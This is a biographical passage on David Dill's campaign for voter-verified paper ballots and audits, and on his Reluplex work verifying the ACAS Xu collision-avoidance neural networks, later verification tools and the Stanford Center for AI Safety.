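In 2008 Dill and Daniel Castro debated in *Point/Counterpoint* whether the United States should ban paperless voting machines. Castro, who opposed a paper mandate, estimated that converting every county to paper would cost over 1.1 billion dollars. Dill replied that optical scanners, which read ballots marked by hand, cost less than touch screens. One scanner can serve a whole polling place. Dill had told the Senate in 2005 that Miami-Dade County was considering scrapping a three-year-old touch-screen system, bought for 24.5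 million dollars, because it was so expensive to run. Castro objected that costs vary by county and must include retraining, storage and recounts. This is a fair objection to any general claim that scanners are cheaper, but Dill's case for paper did not depend on saving money.

Dill acknowledged that adding printers to touch-screen machines was a weaker option. The printers made already expensive machines cost more, and the approach had been tested in few elections. Printers can also jam or run out of paper during voting. He preferred optical scanning as early as 2004, partly because a scanner in the polling place can return a ballot that has too many votes so that the voter can correct it. If the scanner breaks down, people can keep marking ballots and officials can count them later.

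Concerns about access for disabled voters were harder to answer. Gross (2005), in *Senators questions e-voting paper trail*, reports that one senator at the June hearing thought printouts would discriminate against blind people. Dill replied that adding paper made a touch-screen machine no less accessible, and that ballot-marking devices could help disabled voters mark and check a paper ballot. These devices let disabled voters still vote unaided, but a blind voter who has one read the ballot aloud is trusting another computer, so the check is less independent than a sighted voter's.

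Others wanted better testing and certification. At the same hearing, Ted Selker of MIT argued that testing must show whether a program collects votes correctly. In *Testimony on voter verification*, Selker (2005) added that redundant records might improve the check. Castro suggested testing some machines during the election and confirming that the installed software matched the approved version. Such measures make an attack harder, but malicious code may recognize a test, and Dill said nobody could reliably confirm which program was running. Actual practice also fell well short of what was achievable. When source code from Diebold, a leading manufacturer, appeared on the internet, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice found possible attacks that even voters could carry out. Diebold said the machines in use ran updated code.

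Castro's best argument was that paper protects only one part of an election. A voter who checks a ballot still does not know that officials will keep and count it, and people have often stolen or altered paper ballots. He favored end-to-end verification, which uses cryptography to let voters confirm that the final tally includes their ballots without revealing their choices. Dill agreed that paper needs physical security and audits, but thought the cryptographic systems were years from use. Both men cited the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Castro pointed to its finding that malicious software was no harder to use against optical scanners than against DREs. Dill pointed to its conclusion that one person could change a close election on paperless machines, while an attack on scanned ballots would take a much larger team. These findings are compatible because the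 second assumes that officials audit the paper by hand, and paper adds much less protection without those audits.

A later experiment exposed a weakness in step 2. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including J. Alex Halderman, whose hacking of voting machines Dill cited in 2017, ran a mock election with ballot-marking devices that changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. At that rate, if devices altered 100 of 10,000 ballots, officials would receive about seven complaints and might attribute them to voters' own mistakes. An audit would not catch the changes, because the paper and the electronic record would show the same wrong vote. Reminding voters to check their printouts raised the detection rate. Dill already preferred a simpler solution, which is to have most voters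 mark their ballots by hand so that no software can alter what goes on the paper.

### Changes in law and equipment

Dill founded VerifiedVoting.org in July 2003 and the nonprofit Verified Voting Foundation in February 2004. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave him its Pioneer Award for "spearheading and nurturing the popular movement for integrity and transparency in modern elections".

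The Help America Vote Act of 2002 paid for new machines and required a paper record that officials could audit by hand, but did not clearly require that voters see it first. Representative Rush Holt's 2003 bill would have required this, but it did not become law. Meanwhile, California became the first state to require paper records on all machines, in a 2003 decision that took effect in 2006, and by June 2005 Dill counted 22 states with requirements. Reviews in California and Ohio in 2007 strengthened the case for paper records by showing that one person with limited access could plant a virus during one election that would take over a jurisdiction's whole voting system by the next.

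In 2017, Dill wrote "Our Voting System Is Hackable by Foreign Powers" for *Scientific American* (titled "Our Elections Are Not Secure" in print). After Russian interference in the 2016 campaign, he warned that even a medium-sized country could attack voting systems directly, probably without detection. He wrote that about three quarters of voters used paper by then and that 26 states did some kind of manual audit, but that none of these audits were adequate. He wanted every contest audited so that no candidate would have to ask for a recount.

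The share of votes with a paper record rose from 82% in 2016 to 93% in 2020, according to Brennan Center estimates reprinted by Election Law Blog. The center attributed most of the increase to states and localities replacing old paperless machines, often with federal money. The growth of voting by mail during the pandemic also contributed. Dill's campaign helped make paper records a national issue, and he shared the work of bringing about the change with election officials, legislators, other researchers and activists.

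Norden (2024), in *Some Good News for Donald Trump*, expected about 98% of votes in 2024 to be on paper. The latest figure, from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), is 96%, with 69% on hand-marked ballots and 27% on ballot-marking devices. The other 4% are on paperless machines. The two sources may have counted differently, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that any state went back to paperless voting. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that only Louisiana still had machines without a voter-verified paper record. Louisiana has less than 2% of the US population, so the 4% may be out of date or too high.

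Audits have also spread. The Institute for Responsive Government counts 49 states that conduct some check after an election, but this number is not comparable with Dill's 26 because not all of the checks involve counting paper by hand. Walker (2026) explains in *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* that the states' methods include both traditional and risk-limiting audits.

Internet voting raises the original problem again. In 2004 Dill called it "the only idea worse than electronic voting in precincts" but said he was too busy to fight it. He later became the primary author of the *Computer Technologists Statement on Internet Voting*, which argues that a successful pilot cannot show that an internet voting system is safe, because some failures are undetectable and an attacker may wait for a full-scale election.

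Dill was on the boards of both Verified Voting organizations in 2017. Pamela Smith is now Verified Voting's president and chief executive (Verified Voting, *Who We Are*). On the night of the November 2026 midterms, she credited paper ballots and other safeguards with a smooth election day and asked the public to let officials finish their counts and audits (Emerson, 2026, *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections*).

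## Verifying neural networks with Reluplex

In 2017 Dill took up the verification of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that either proves that a network has a stated property or finds an input that violates it. Dill was one of the paper's five authors, all then at Stanford.

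The project applied SMT solving to a problem from aviation. Mykel Kochenderfer had helped develop ACAS X, a new family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Kyle Julian had worked with him on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Dill knew about solvers. Barrett, Dill's former student, had returned to Stanford in 2016 after 14 years at New York University. According to the biography for his 2018 talk *Towards Formally Verified Deep Neural Networks*, Barrett also worked at 0-In, which Dill helped found.

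ACAS Xu chose its advice from a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and others explored replacing the table with neural networks, and 45 small ones could replace it in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any real-valued distance, angle or speed, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones.

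### Two cases for every node

A network of this kind consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x). If $V_{i-1}$ holds the values of one layer, $W_i$ the weights and $B_i$ the constants, the next layer is

$$V_i = \max(0,\; W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

A node is active if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Once we know which nodes are active, only linear constraints remain, and standard software solves those quickly. But 300 nodes allow $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive nodes, about $2\times10^{90}$.

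Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints is NP-complete, so a better encoding is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. A proposed solution can be checked by running the network, but no known algorithm always finds a solution, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Their proof turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and must decide whether all the clauses can hold together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

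$$y = 1-\max(0,\; 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This gives 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. The negation of $q$ is $1-q$, and all $n$ clauses hold exactly when their outputs add up to $n$. Extra nodes keep each real-valued input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

### Repairing first and splitting later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that may violate some bounds and repairs them one at a time, until every bound holds or some violation has no possible repair. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, $b$ before the function and $f$ after it, and lets them disagree temporarily. The search proceeds as follows:

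1. Write down what a violation of the property would look like, as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.
2. If a variable is outside its bounds, adjust it and the variables linked to it. If no adjustment can help, this case has no solution.
3. When all bounds hold, pick a ReLU for which $f \ne \max(0,b)$ and change one of the two variables to match the other. This may push something else out of bounds, so return to step 2.
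4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with the node active in one case and inactive in the other.
5. Stop when every constraint holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has failed, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input $x$, two hidden nodes and one output $y$:

$$b_1 = x,\qquad b_2 = -x,\qquad y = f_1+f_2$$

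The solver must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It can, since this network returns any non-negative input unchanged. The solver starts with all variables set to 0 and has to find values that work.

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
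| Raise $y$, and $f_1$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $f_1 \ne \max(0,b_1)$ |
| Raise $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_1 \ne x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_2 \ne -x$ |
| Lower $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Two ReLUs allow four cases, but Reluplex found the answer without splitting on either.

Bounds can also determine which case of a ReLU applies without any search. Suppose we want to know whether the output $y$ can reach 1.5. Since $x$ is between 0 and 1, $b_2$ is never positive, so $f_2=0$. And $f_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1 and cannot reach 1.5. Reluplex keeps tightening such bounds as it runs. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the bounds determined the rest. When a case fails, the program traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth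 of eight nested splits, the program can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

### The ACAS Xu study

Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

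Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five other solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

CVC4 was descended from Dill and Barrett's solvers. Gurobi, a linear optimization program, was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out when it could not. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measured how fast the programs find examples and gives little evidence of how fast they prove that none exist. Reluplex also had the advantage of floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results but is much faster than the exact arithmetic of the SMT solvers.

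The main study tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. In 171 tests, each of one property on one network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in five. The table shows seven of the properties. Reluplex proved the other three, each on a single network.

| Property | Result | Total time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|
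| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| In certain encounters with the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
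| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The 41 proofs of the first property needed about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ cases.

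The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable to the engineers. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

The violation of the last property was a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The researchers later corrected it in a different network, according to *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

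Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. They call a network $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same advisory for every $x'$ with

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \le \delta$$

which means that no single input value changes by more than $\delta$. They tried five arbitrary points on one network. At three of them the advisory was stable for every $\delta$ up to 0.1, the largest they tested. At the other two it was stable for 0.025 but not for 0.05. Larger neighborhoods were much more expensive. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for $\delta=0.01$ and four hours for $\delta=0.1$.

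These results don't cover the rest of the input space. To prove robustness everywhere, Reluplex has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. This worked only for small networks.

### Limits of the proofs

Rounding errors can invalidate Reluplex's proofs. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots, the steps in which simplex exchanges one variable for another, and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in an answer but do not guarantee that it is correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Murphi had the same weakness when it used hash compaction, though its users could calculate the chance of a missed error. Among other remedies, Katz and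 colleagues suggested having the solver produce proofs that a separate program could check, as CVC had done.

The proofs also cover only the networks' advisories, while whether two aircraft avoid a collision depends on the sensors, how the aircraft responds to the advisory and what the intruder does. Other researchers had already analyzed an ACAS X lookup table to identify regions in which no collision could occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

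ACAS Xu was a favorable test case in other respects. Its networks were small, and each input had a clear physical meaning. The engineers also had a lookup table that defined the intended behavior, and few neural networks come with anything like that.

### Verification since 2017

Dill also co-wrote the 2019 paper on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou handles other piecewise-linear functions besides ReLU and can divide a query among several processors. In 2024 Dill and his four Reluplex co-authors received the CAV Award for applying computer-aided verification to real-world deep neural networks. It was Dill's third CAV Award, and nobody else on CAV's list of recipients has three.

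Researchers still build on the original tool. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which process images, but Reluplex checks only the final, fully connected layers. When it finds a counterexample, a separate procedure tries to work backward to an actual image, and sometimes fails. A proof for the final layers covers small changes in the features that the earlier layers extract, rather than small changes in the image itself.

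The leading verifier is now α,β-CROWN, which works mainly by calculating bounds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank it first of 13 tools. Marabou did not take part.

The two-node network shows the idea behind α,β-CROWN. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1. Bounding the nodes separately gives $f_1\le1$ and $f_2\le1$, hence $y\le2$. The true maximum is 1, because the two nodes are never active together. Linear bounds keep track of how each node depends on the input:

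$$f_1\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad f_2\le\frac{1-x}{2}$$

Their sum is 1, so this proves $y\le1$ without a split. On larger networks the bounds are often too loose to prove the property. When that happens, the program splits the problem into cases, much as Reluplex does, and calculates tighter bounds for each. Graphics processors do these calculations very efficiently.

The competition's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with much larger ones such as the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organizers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

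Rounding remains a problem even for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification with no tolerance when the organizers run the network. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, because the organizers' run also rounds, while many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers.

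They still call neural network verification an open problem, and large language models are much further out of reach. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Some verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, support transformers, the type of network behind language models, so the architecture is not the main obstacle. The models' size is an obstacle, and specifying what to verify may be a harder one. Researchers can easily write inequalities saying that no pixel changes by more than a certain amount, but nobody has a comparable definition of a truthful or harmless answer.

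### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

Three of the Reluplex authors were part of the early team at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit known for its 2023 statement on extinction risk. An early, undated version of the Stanford center's prospectus for corporate members, *Affiliates Program*, lists four professors: Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for robots and other autonomous systems that interact with people.

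The prospectus justifies the Center's work in much the same way as the Reluplex paper justifies verification. Researchers understand the algorithms that train AI systems quite well, but the resulting systems are very hard to reason about, which is unsatisfactory if they are to control anything safety-critical. The Center divided its research into formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency. The formal techniques included writing specifications for systems with AI components, verifying those systems and generating test cases automatically.

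The Center has since expanded beyond verification. A later edition of the *Affiliates Program* lists 15 professors, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) adds the safety of large language models and AI governance to its research areas. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao are now co-directors, and Dill is a faculty affiliate. The overview cites his work on Reluplex and lists him as a co-author of the Center's "SAFE whitepaper".

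Dill's position on AI safety is clearest in the Reluplex paper. He and his co-authors argued that slight changes in input can make neural networks react wrongly, which could make vehicles and aircraft unsafe. They said automatic verification is badly needed because people cannot check large networks by hand. They did not discuss existential risk.

Barrett later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for AI systems that come with a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification in that model. It also argues that the main alternative approaches to AI safety are inadequate. Dill was not a co-author, and he does not seem to have published a statement on existential risk from AI.
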